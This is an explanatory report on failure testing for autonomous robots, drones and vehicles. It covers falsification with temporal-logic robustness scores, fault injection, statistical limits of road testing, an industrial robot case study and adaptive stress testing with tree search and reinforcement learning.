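# Failure testing in the safety assurance of autonomous robots and drones

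## What is tested, and what counts as a failure

Failure testing is the search, before an autonomous machine goes into service, for conditions under which it breaks a safety requirement. Engineers apply it to self-driving cars, drones, inspection robots and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. They do much of it in simulation, because a simulated crash damages nothing and a real one may kill somebody. The wider activity goes by the name of safety validation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it as the process of ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical machinery interact over time, so the term takes in robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers.)

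A company uses failure test results to decide whether to release a product, and a regulator may use them to decide whether to approve it. How far either can rely on them depends first on what the testers ran and what they agreed to count as a failure.

### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the robot, vehicle or drone software whose safety is in question. It can be the whole machine or one layer of it. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, tested only the bottom layer of an experimental planetary rover's software, which drives the hardware. They randomly altered a valid sequence of commands so that some arrived when the rover should reject them. They treated the layer as a *black box*, recording its inputs and outputs without examining its code. Most failure testing of complex robots is black-box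 testing.

The *environment model* represents everything the system under test will encounter, including the wind, the road surface and other traffic. *Disturbances* are what the tester varies from run to run, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A *requirement* defines what must never happen. The *simulator* runs the system and environment together, moment by moment, and records the result.

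From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a drone inspects a high-voltage power line in gusty wind. One pass along the line lasts 60 seconds, and the drone must stay at least 3 m from the conductor, the live wire, throughout. Once a second, the simulator draws a random gust and applies it to the drone. The system under test is the drone's perception and flight-control software, and the disturbances are the 60 gusts.

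In the notation of Corso and colleagues, a pass is a disturbance sequence $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \ldots, x_{60})$, and the simulator is a function $f$ that turns it into a record of everything that happened, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The record either satisfies the requirement $\psi$ or violates it. Testers often write $\psi$ in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, because a computer can then check it without argument. For the drone it reads

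$$\psi: \quad \Box_{[0,60]}\,(d \geq 3)$$

or in words: at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds, the distance $d$ to the conductor is at least 3 m. Corso and colleagues give a requirement of the same form from aviation, under which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically.

Even this small problem is hard to test. The distance depends on both the drone and the wire, which also swings in the wind, so nobody can check the requirement by examining the drone alone. A violation also results from a sequence of events rather than a single one, since a harmless gust at second 20 may leave the drone badly placed for the gust at second 21. If each gust could take only ten values, there would be $10^{60}$ different passes. A drone that is nearly ready for release will complete almost all of them without a violation, so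 a tester who picks passes at random will rarely see one.

Software engineers divide up a single test slightly differently. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, takes four elements from the international software-testing standards: a precondition, a test input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. For a robot, the precondition alone includes its starting position, its map, its configuration and its own estimate of where it is. The difficulty of keeping all of these the same between runs helps to explain the preference for simulators, which make runs cheap and repeatable. Among the reviewed papers that dealt mainly with the test environment, 43 concerned simulation and 13 concerned real-world tests. However, simulators do not reproduce friction, bending materials and sensor noise well, so a simulated result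 may not hold for the real machine.

### Two meanings of "failure"

Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the specification. If the drone is required to stay at least 3 m away, it fails if it spends half a second at 2.9 m, even if nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. It does not fail if it lurches alarmingly but never comes closer than 3.1 m. If 3 m is the wrong distance, the tests will therefore count the wrong events as failures. The advantage of this definition is that if a bad event must never happen, one recorded run in which it happens is enough to show a failure.

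"Failure" has a narrower meaning in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the rules under which EU authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition, in hardware or software, that can cause a failure, and a failure as "the termination of an intended behaviour of a component or a system" because of a fault. Its "failure scenarios" therefore involve components that break down, such as a dead sensor or a steering motor that stops responding.

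The two definitions give different results when a machine makes a mistake without anything breaking. Suppose low sun shines into the inspection drone's camera. Every part works and the code runs as written, but the glare leads the perception software to place the conductor farther away than it is, and the drone drifts to 2.6 m. In the testing literature this is a serious failure. Under the EU wording (borrowed here for a drone, since the regulation covers only road vehicles) it is not a failure, because no intended behaviour terminated and no abnormal condition triggered the event. The regulation covers such events under other terms. Its "critical scenarios" include low sunlight glaring cameras, and its "operational safety" covers missed detections and sunlight as hazards without system faults. The international standard for this kind of risk in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the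 intended functionality* (2022), which concerns hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance of a function.

The wider definition seems better for testing because it rests on something a tester can measure. Two engineers can disagree about whether the drone was faulty and still agree that it came within 2.6 m of the wire. One could argue that it was faulty all along, since somebody should have made it cope with glare. Software-testing researchers tend to take this view, and Chur and colleagues trace failures to underlying faults such as erroneous or missing code. But it is hard to identify the missing code in a perception system that learned its task from examples.

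Conversely, if one of the drone's six motors stops and the flight controller compensates so well that the drone never comes closer than 4 m, that is a failure in the EU sense but not in the testing sense. A manufacturer that passes every "failure scenario" has therefore shown how its system copes with broken parts, but not how it copes with glare. The EU rules also require critical and ordinary traffic scenarios, so the law has no gap here, but a reader who takes the phrase "failure scenario" literally could easily imagine a gap or overlook one. From here on, *failure* means a violated requirement, and *fault* means an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure.

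### Why operating the system and waiting is not enough

Instead of searching for failures, a developer can measure common ones by operating the machine in ordinary conditions and counting what goes wrong. However, it would take a very long time to measure rare, serious failures this way.

Suppose that some event, such as a fatal accident, happens at a constant average rate of $r$ per hour, each occurrence independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is then $e^{-rt}$. A clean record is evidence against the rate $r$ to the extent that such a record would be surprising at that rate, and the usual threshold for surprise is 5%. Setting $e^{-rt} = 0.05$ gives

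$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

It takes about $3/r$ hours with no events to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the event rate is no higher than $r$ per hour. This confidence level means that a system with a rate of $r$ or higher would run that long without an event at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. If one event occurs during the trial, the requirement rises to about $4.7/r$ hours.

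The same rule applies to the hypothetical drone if we count passes. If its operator will tolerate one breach of the 3 m limit in a million passes, showing that the drone meets this target would take about three million passes without a breach. At one minute per pass, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, of continuous flight. The wind during testing would also have to be typical of the wind in operation.

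For road vehicles, the EU regulation gives a value that can be used in the formula. A footnote to its performance requirements gives an indicative acceptance criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing automated driving systems to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can demonstrate that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules with effect from 24 March 2026, added requirements for automated parking and reworded several definitions. It did not change the definitions of fault and failure or the annex containing the footnote, so the criterion remains in the current text.

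At $r = 10^{-7}$, the formula requires about 30 million hours without a death, which would take one vehicle running day and night about 3,400 years.

The argument became well known for cars in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked it out in miles. Americans had suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. (At that speed the EU criterion works out at roughly 750 million miles, so it is the stricter of the two.)

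That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet whose true fatality rate matched the human one would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. About 96 people would die over that distance, and the same hundred cars would take 400 years to cover it. Injuries and crashes are far more frequent, so a few million miles without any could be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than human drivers on those measures. Early road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about minor harm, but very little about deaths.

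A bigger fleet shortens the wait, since ten thousand vehicles that each run ten hours a day accumulate 30 million hours in 300 days. But a company with ten thousand vehicles carrying the public has already decided to release them, and the evidence was meant to inform that decision. The number of hours required is therefore an obstacle to proving safety before release, but much less of an obstacle to measuring it afterwards.

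Computer scientists had met the problem long before anyone applied it to driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour on airliners. They put the question in Bayesian terms: what should an observer believe about the next failure after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without one? For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives a further $t$ hours is

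$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, there is only an even chance of another thousand without one. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting from a strong prior belief. The conclusion then rests mostly on that belief, which something other than the test has to justify.

Their argument also requires the trial to resemble the real job and the software to stay the same, and robot developers find both conditions hard to meet. Every repair may introduce a new fault, and strictly speaking, the failure-free hours recorded before the repair belong to a different program. Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test data from one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's current average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.

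### Three questions a tester can ask

If waiting for failures takes too long, testers have to provoke them, and a simulator lets them choose the disturbances. The right choice depends on what they want to know. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks.

*Falsification* is the search for any disturbance sequence that leads to a violation, that is, any $\mathbf{x}$ for which $f(\mathbf{x})$ does not satisfy $\psi$. It needs no information about how common the disturbances are, which makes it a good way to uncover weaknesses that nobody had thought of. It can also find failures that have little practical relevance. For example, sixty storm-force gusts from alternating sides will surely push the example drone into the wire, but an operator who keeps drones on the ground in storms learns little from this. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

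To find the most likely failure, the tester needs a probability $p(\mathbf{x})$ for each sequence, taken from weather records or expert judgement. These assumed probabilities of ordinary operation make up the *nominal distribution*. The most likely failure is the sequence with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$ among those that end in a violation. For the drone, it might be a run of moderate gusts from one side just as it slows down near a pylon. An engineer would want to fix this failure before the first flight.

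*How often will it fail?* Here the tester adds up the probability of every sequence that ends in a violation:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the pass violates the requirement and zero otherwise, so its average over passes drawn from the nominal distribution is the share that fail. Corso and colleagues consider this the important number for acceptance and certification. It is also the number most sensitive to errors in the nominal distribution.

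An answer to one of these questions can be badly misleading if it is taken as an answer to another. For example, the most likely failing sequence for the drone might have a probability of only one in a billion. But if a million other sequences also fail and are about as likely, the drone will breach its limit about once in every thousand passes.

Formal verification can avoid this sampling by representing the system as a mathematical model and either finding a violation or proving that none exists. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers such methods alongside falsification and failure probability estimation. Applying proof to whole robots raises two difficulties. The first is that a proof has to account for every possible execution. Engineers have verified properties of small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions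 or billions of parameters generally too large. Better tools may well ease that difficulty. The second would remain even with perfect tools because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product itself in the real world. An engineer might prove that the drone's flight controller holds the 3 m limit in every gust below some speed, but the proof would assume that the camera reports the wire's position correctly, which it fails to do in the glare case.

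## Searching for any failure

A falsification search succeeds as soon as it finds one pass that violates the requirement. A tester could draw gusts at random until the inspection drone comes too close to the wire, but learning only that each pass was safe doesn't help the tester choose what to try next. If the tester also knows how close each pass came to a violation, they can try more passes like the worst ones. Falsification methods therefore turn the requirement into a score that falls as a pass gets closer to a violation, and use an optimiser to search for the inputs that make the score as small as possible.

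### Turning a requirement into a score

Most testers write the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as $d \geq 3$. Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time: *always* ($\Box$), *eventually* ($\Diamond$) and *until*. The drone's requirement, $\Box_{[0,60]}\,(d \geq 3)$, needs only "always". A requirement to get within 5 m of the last pylon at some point during the pass would use "eventually". *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, points out that engineers have to write these formulas by hand. The search does not test for any danger that they leave out.

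Each run then receives a *robustness value*, which a computer works out from a few rules:

- A comparison such as $d \geq 3$ scores its margin, $d - 3$.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

For the drone, this gives

$$\rho = \min_{t}\,(d_t - 3)$$

Suppose the simulator records distances of 6.2, 4.1, 3.4 and 5.0 m at four moments in a pass of the hypothetical drone. The margins above the 3 m limit are 3.2, 1.1, 0.4 and 2.0 m, and the robustness value is the smallest of these, +0.4. If the distance falls to 2.7 m in another pass, the value is −0.3, which means the drone broke the limit by 0.3 m.

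This score counts only the worst moment, so a pass that hovers at 3.4 m for a full minute scores the same as one that touches 3.4 m once. It can also mislead when a requirement mixes quantities. The aircraft rule from the previous section, for example, forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At any moment its score is the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$. If the aircraft are 900 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the score is 400, and it stays at 400 even if the vertical gap shrinks to zero. The optimiser therefore gets no signal that one of the two conditions for a violation has been met. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large values can dominate the score in this way. Rescaling each quantity helps, but the tester may not know their ranges in advance.

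The optimiser generates a gust sequence, the simulator runs it, and a program computes the robustness value. The optimiser then uses that value to choose the next sequence. The search stops when the value falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

Testers often simplify the disturbances before they search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a common method, which is to choose values only at evenly spaced moments and join them with straight lines. If the tester sets the wind every 12 seconds, describing the wind during a drone pass takes six numbers instead of 60, which makes the search much easier. However, no test can then include a sharp one-second gust, so if such gusts are what push the drone into the wire, the search will never find that failure.

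### Where searches get stuck

Random search doesn't use the scores, so misleading scores can't affect it, but it is slow. If one pass in 100,000 fails, it will need about 100,000 passes on average to find a failure. It is still worth running as a baseline to check whether a more elaborate method is any better.

Methods that learn from earlier scores can get stuck in a *local minimum*, a pass that scores lower than all similar passes but not lowest overall. For example, gusts from the north might bring the drone to 3.2 m, and every small change to them might leave it farther away, while very different gusts from the south would bring it to 2.7 m. A search that accepts only improvements would never leave the north gusts. *Simulated annealing* can escape because it sometimes accepts a pass with a higher score. It accepts a rise of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ controls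 how readily the search accepts such rises. At $\beta = 10$ per metre, it would accept a pass that is 0.1 m farther away 37% of the time, and one that is 0.5 m farther away less than 1% of the time.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of passes. It splices together parts of the lowest-scoring ones, alters some gusts at random, and repeats. Corso and colleagues consider it effective for very large input spaces and cite its use on systems that keep several aircraft apart. But it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest score, and it stalls when the population is so uniform that splicing produces nothing new.

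*Bayesian optimisation* is a more natural choice if each simulation takes minutes or hours. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the scores of untried passes, and simulates the pass that looks most worth trying. It also handles simulators whose results vary slightly between runs. The usual model, a Gaussian process, scales badly to many dimensions and data points. Six wind settings should be manageable, but sixty separate gusts may well be too many.

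*Tree search* builds passes piece by piece instead of proposing them whole. The best-known version, the rapidly exploring random tree, stores the situations the simulator has already reached. It picks a target situation at random, finds the nearest stored situation, tries gusts that might lead from there to the target, and stores the resulting situation. Many passes can then share the same first 30 seconds. The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier situation, either directly or by exact replay. It gets stuck when gusts can produce only a small share of the target situations, because it keeps trying to extend the same few branches towards situations the drone cannot reach. Long passes may also need impractically large trees.

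No method is best for every system, and published comparisons need to be read with some care. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition in which six tools searched for violations in shared models, including a car's automatic transmission, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance and a pacemaker. One tool, ATheNA, combined the automatic robustness value with scoring rules its team wrote after reverse-engineering each model. For example, the rule for the transmission's speed limit favoured high throttle and low brake. This is a sensible way to find failures, but its success depends partly on human insight into the model that someone testing a true black box would not have.

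### What a found failure proves, and what a failed search proves

A failing run proves that at least one failure exists in this simulator, under these disturbances. Anyone with the simulator can check it by running the same input again, as the competition's organisers did with the inputs that teams submitted. The check matters because some tools do part of their search on an approximation of the original model. ARIsTEO, which targets models that take hours to simulate, searches a fast approximation and then tries each apparent failure on the original, where some turn out to be false alarms. A confirmed failure does not show how often the system would fail in service, or whether the real machine would fail at all.

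A search that finds no failure proves much less than people tend to assume. The evaluation in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used requirements that simulated annealing could violate in 55% to 90% of attempts, based on a thousand preliminary runs. A single search therefore had a 10% to 45% chance of missing a violation that existed. The researchers deliberately chose requirements in this range, so these rates are not typical. The evaluation also recorded when a search had gone 300 iterations without improving, which suggests a local minimum. A tester who saw only that the search had stopped improving could easily mistake this for a sign of safety.

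Repeated searches that find nothing are informative once someone has measured the miss rate. If one search misses a violation 45% of the time, five independent searches will all miss it about 2% of the time ($0.45^5$). But nobody knows the miss rate for a failure that nobody has found. A tester can roughly estimate it by planting known faults in the drone's software and counting how many the search finds, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. A week of searching without finding a failure should therefore carry little weight unless the tester also shows how well the same search finds faults that are known to exist.

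### Feeding the system bad data

*Fault injection* deliberately introduces errors, such as a nonsensical number from the drone's distance sensor, to show how the drone responds, which testing with gusts cannot reveal. When the errors are invalid inputs or stressful conditions, engineers call this *robustness testing*. Despite the name, it need not involve robustness values.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for this called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures) and applied it to 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries over five years. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 150 of the bugs ASTAA had found in 11 projects.

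The parts of a robot's software usually communicate by sending messages over an internal network. ASTAA intercepts these messages and alters some of them while the robot runs. A typical test changes one field of one type of message, for a limited time, to a value from a list of values known to cause problems, such as infinity or "not a number" (NaN, the result of an undefined calculation). All other messages pass through unchanged, because a robot constantly reacts to feedback and a stream of pure nonsense would stop it before it did much worth testing. Of the 133 bugs that the team could classify in this respect, 74 appeared only if normal messages came before or after the bad one.

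A single bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, and a single message with several bad fields was enough for another 22%. One vehicle accelerated indefinitely after its measured speed became NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with the speed limit always returned false, so the software never detected that the vehicle was over the limit. Another vehicle exceeded its limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit. Simple checks on incoming data would have prevented all but 14 of the bugs.

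These figures cover only the bugs that ASTAA found, and most of the systems were prototypes. The team did not run other testing methods for comparison. Still, the errors are basic enough that it would be rash to assume a finished product has none of them.

The results also depend heavily on what the tester counts as a failure. Traditional robustness testing looks for programs that crash or freeze. In one ASTAA project with a written safety specification, 64% of the bugs broke the specification without causing a crash or freeze. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues tested how well violations of hand-written safety rules could be detected in a simulated commercial warehouse robot. Watching for crashes caught only 6% of the violations. A program that flagged unusual patterns of computer activity caught up to 50%, but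 a quarter of its alarms were false. Even this program missed at least half of the violations that the tests had triggered.

### A search tool inside a robot company

Most falsification research uses models that outsiders can download. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) reports a rarer case, in which the Zurich firm ANYbotics used a search tool for six months on its own product, ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. The tool, Surrealist, came from earlier research on drones that run PX4, an open-source autopilot. Adapting it to a walking robot took three months, with the lead researcher spending about 80% of his time on it, but required only about 600 lines of new code in the two main programs.

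Surrealist starts from a simple scene, the *seed*, and uses evolutionary search to move, resize and rotate the obstacles. It scores each scene by the robot's smallest distance to any obstacle, much like the drone's distance to the wire. In the pilot, the robot had to walk 10 m in each of five seeds: two boxes side by side, two boxes offset from each other, two cylinders, a narrow corridor and an L-shaped corridor. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision. Most failed runs ended in a timeout or a *safety stop*, in which a protective function halted the robot close to an obstacle.

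The researchers tested two experimental navigation algorithms, A and B. They generated one set of tests against A, ran both algorithms on it, and then generated a new set against B.

| Algorithm | Search aimed at | Tests | Success | Safety stop | Other, such as timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B | B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

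Algorithm A had the most trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. It either kept going until the safety function stopped it or searched for another route until time ran out. It succeeded in 75.0% of the cylinder tests but only 23.1% of the L-shaped corridor tests.

B did far better on the shared tests, but the search had tuned those tests to A's weaknesses. A fairer comparison uses the tests aimed at each algorithm, and B still leads on those by 68.3% to 40.3%. The search against B had mixed results. In the scene with offset boxes, B did better on the tests aimed at it (89.8%) than on those aimed at A (69.2%), though it also made more safety stops (8.3%, compared with none on A's tests). The pilot did not compare Surrealist with random placement of obstacles, so it is unclear how much the search contributed beyond producing many cluttered scenes. None of these percentages is an estimate of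 how often ANYmal fails at a customer's site, because the search was designed to find failures.

After the pilot, ANYbotics engineers used three of the seeds to generate tests for the navigation software in their current release, then reran the tests on four candidates for the next release. The company kept the tests, failures and success rates confidential, so the public evidence from this phase is mainly a survey of eight of its engineers. Three had used the tools directly, and five knew them from presentations and discussions.

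All eight rated the framework effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures. On a five-point scale, they rated its scenarios an average of 4.3 for realism and 3.6 for difficulty. They rated the framework 4.6 for its usefulness in comparing algorithms, but only 3.3 for its help in finding root causes. Three reported a significant gain in efficiency, while four thought its speed was comparable to existing methods and saw automation as the main benefit. One would not release a navigation algorithm without first testing it with Surrealist.

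These opinions are favourable, but they come from a small group inside one company. Engineers also discovered two new types of failure during field tests of the current release, not with Surrealist, and only then asked for Surrealist tests aimed at them. The tool seems to have been useful for reproducing and studying those failures.

### Learned robots under wear and load

Some newer robot arms run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboStress, a simulated benchmark that tests what happens when the arm does not move quite as the network commands. It applies seven fixed scenarios rather than searching for failures, covering a heavy payload, changes in temperature, and wear in the gears and joints. Each scenario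 increases some combination of friction, slack in the gears, flexing of the joints and errors in compensating for gravity.

The network π0.5 completed 97.0% of its tasks in the undisturbed simulator, and an average of 49.1% across the seven scenarios. Slack that grew with temperature reduced its success only to 83.4%, but wear in all the joints reduced it to 29.5%. Training the network on randomly altered commands raised the average only to 51.0%, possibly because random noise doesn't resemble the errors of a worn joint, which depend on the arm's position and recent movements.

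The size of these drops depends on how severe the researchers made the conditions. For example, the full setting multiplies the slack in the gears by 15. They did compare the payload model with a real arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and after adjustment the model matched the arm's deviations better than random noise did. "Failure" here also means an unfinished task, which may be harmless. Lee and colleagues' remedy, which updates the network during use, raised average success to 56.6%, but they state that such gains are not safety guarantees.

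A fixed set of scenarios makes it easy to compare networks, and a named cause such as joint wear gives engineers something to work on. But a fixed set can only reveal weaknesses to conditions that somebody thought to include, whereas a search can combine conditions in ways nobody planned.

### Absurd and unavoidable accidents

A common objection to that freedom is that optimisers find accidents nobody should care about, and a team that receives a hundred such reports will soon stop reading them. A robustness value does not distinguish plausible accidents from absurd ones. In the competition's transmission model, for example, the search may apply the throttle and the brake at the same time. Other accidents are plausible but unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 3 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in about a fifth of a second, too soon for any braking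 system to stop it.

Testers usually respond by constraining the disturbances. For the invented drone, the tester could cap gusts at 12 m/s and changes in the wind at 3 m/s from one second to the next. Where rules are harder to express as limits, the tester can add a penalty to the score. Corso and colleagues describe work on driving that penalises simulated road users for breaking traffic laws, so that the search looks for accidents in which they obey the law.

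This mostly answers the complaint about absurd accidents, but whoever decides what counts as absurd can be wrong. ASTAA found that one robot's arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and strike the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the report because they thought the input implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the fault on the real robot and seriously damaged an expensive tool at the end of its arm. It therefore seems wise to keep constraints loose at first and tighten them only when there is evidence, such as wind records, that the excluded conditions do not occur.

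Constraints are less effective at excluding unavoidable accidents, since the pedestrian may be breaking no rule. Running the same test on a different controller is a better check, and the ANYbotics pilot allows a rough calculation of this kind. In the tests aimed at algorithm A, A succeeded in 40.3% and algorithm B in 71.2%, so B must have succeeded where A failed in at least 30.9% of the tests. Since A failed 59.7% of the tests, at least 52% of its failures were avoidable. When both algorithms fail, this check cannot show whether the failure was avoidable.

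Even sensible constraints don't distinguish likely sequences from unlikely ones. They allow sixty gusts in a row just under the cap, which the drone might never meet in years of work, as well as the gusts of an ordinary breezy afternoon. To decide which failures to address first, the tester needs a search that also accounts for how likely each sequence is.

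## Searching for the most likely failure

A gust sequence that pushes the inspection drone into the wire matters more if ordinary weather could produce it. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) looks for the failing sequence that is most probable under the nominal distribution, which gives the assumed probabilities of ordinary conditions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding this sequence is useful because it exposes a weakness that engineers can fix, and because no other failing sequence is more likely. The total failure rate could still be high, since many unlikely sequences can add up, as in the earlier example of a million.

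Suppose that in the invented example the gusts are independent from second to second and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A gust of $z$ standard deviations then has a log-density of $-z^2/2$ plus a constant. (Density is probability per unit of wind speed. Taking logarithms lets the tester add where they would otherwise multiply.) Now take two passes that both end in a failure. One has a single gust of 4 standard deviations, the other has three gusts of 2 in a row, and the air is still for the rest of each pass. Both passes contain sixty gusts, so the constants are the same and drop out:

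$$-\frac{4^2}{2} = -8 \qquad\qquad 3 \times \left(-\frac{2^2}{2}\right) = -6$$

The ratio of the densities is $e^{-6-(-8)} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the pass with three moderate gusts is about 7.4 times as likely as the one with the strong gust. A falsification search would rank the two by distance instead. If the strong gust brought the drone to 2.4 m and the moderate ones brought it to 2.8 m, the search would rank the strong gust first.

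### The wind as the decision-maker

AST uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. Here the program learns to control the wind while the drone's software stays the same, whereas an engineer would normally use reinforcement learning to train the drone.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions that a program makes one step at a time. For the drone, its parts would be:

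- The *state* is everything the simulator needs to continue the pass, including the positions and speeds of the drone and the wire and whatever the drone's software holds in memory.
- The *action* is the next gust. In general, it is the next disturbance.
- The *transition* is one second of simulation, in which the simulator applies the gust, the drone responds, and a new state results.
- The *reward* is a number that the program receives at each step.

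A pass ends when the drone comes within 3 m of the conductor or when the 60 seconds are up. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the pass ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the pass ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x \mid s)$ is the density of disturbance $x$ in state $s$, $R_E$ is a bonus for reaching a failure, and $d$ is the *miss distance*, which measures how far the pass was from failing. For the drone, $d$ could be the robustness value.

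The program tries to maximise the total reward over a pass. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, a failing pass earns

$$G = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E = \log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E$$

The product is the density of the whole gust sequence. Every failing pass receives the same bonus, and the logarithm of a number rises with the number, so the failing pass with the highest total is the most likely failing pass.

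This works only if the bonus is large enough for failing passes to outscore safe ones. A pass in still air has a log-density of 0 (constants again dropped). If the drone stays 6 m from the wire, the miss distance is 3 and the total score is −3. The failure with three moderate gusts would score −6 without a bonus, so the program would learn to produce still air, but a bonus of 100 raises that failure's score to 94. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer get the same effect by giving failures no bonus and subtracting a large number, such as 10,000, from runs that end without a failure.

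Once the bonus is large enough, the miss distance has no effect on which pass gets the highest reward. It guides the program before it has found any failure, when the likelihood term alone would lead it towards calm weather. The reward also does not depend on how severe a failure is, so a pass that ends at 2.9 m gets the same bonus as one that hits the wire.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

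Lee and colleagues solve the problem with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of gust sequences and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Each iteration starts at the beginning of the pass. From a situation $s$ that is already in the tree, the search picks the gust $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q$ is the average reward that followed earlier tries of this gust. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of those visits that used this gust. The second term favours rarely tried gusts, and $c$ sets how strongly. When the search reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds that situation, finishes the pass with random gusts, and updates the averages along the route.

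Wind speed is continuous, so the search could try a new gust every time and never learn much about any of them. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new gust only while the number already tried is below $kN(s)^\alpha$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. With Lee and colleagues' settings of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the search can try about 25 different gusts in a hundred visits.

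If a simulator is a black box that doesn't expose its internal state, the search can choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a random number generator, and let the simulator turn them into disturbances such as gusts. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any situation by replaying them. However, strong gusts rarely come up, because each gust is a random draw from the nominal distribution, and only about one draw in 16,000 is more than 4 standard deviations from the mean.

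*Deep reinforcement learning* replaces the tree with a neural network, which takes in the current state and outputs a probability distribution. The program draws the next gust from this distribution. After each batch of passes, training adjusts the network to make the gusts that led to high totals more probable. As Lipkis and Agogino point out in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a tree is useful only for the starting position it grew from. A network can apply what it has learned to similar situations, including new starting positions.

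*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two solvers on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The solvers controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search (average run) | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
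|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, farther back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

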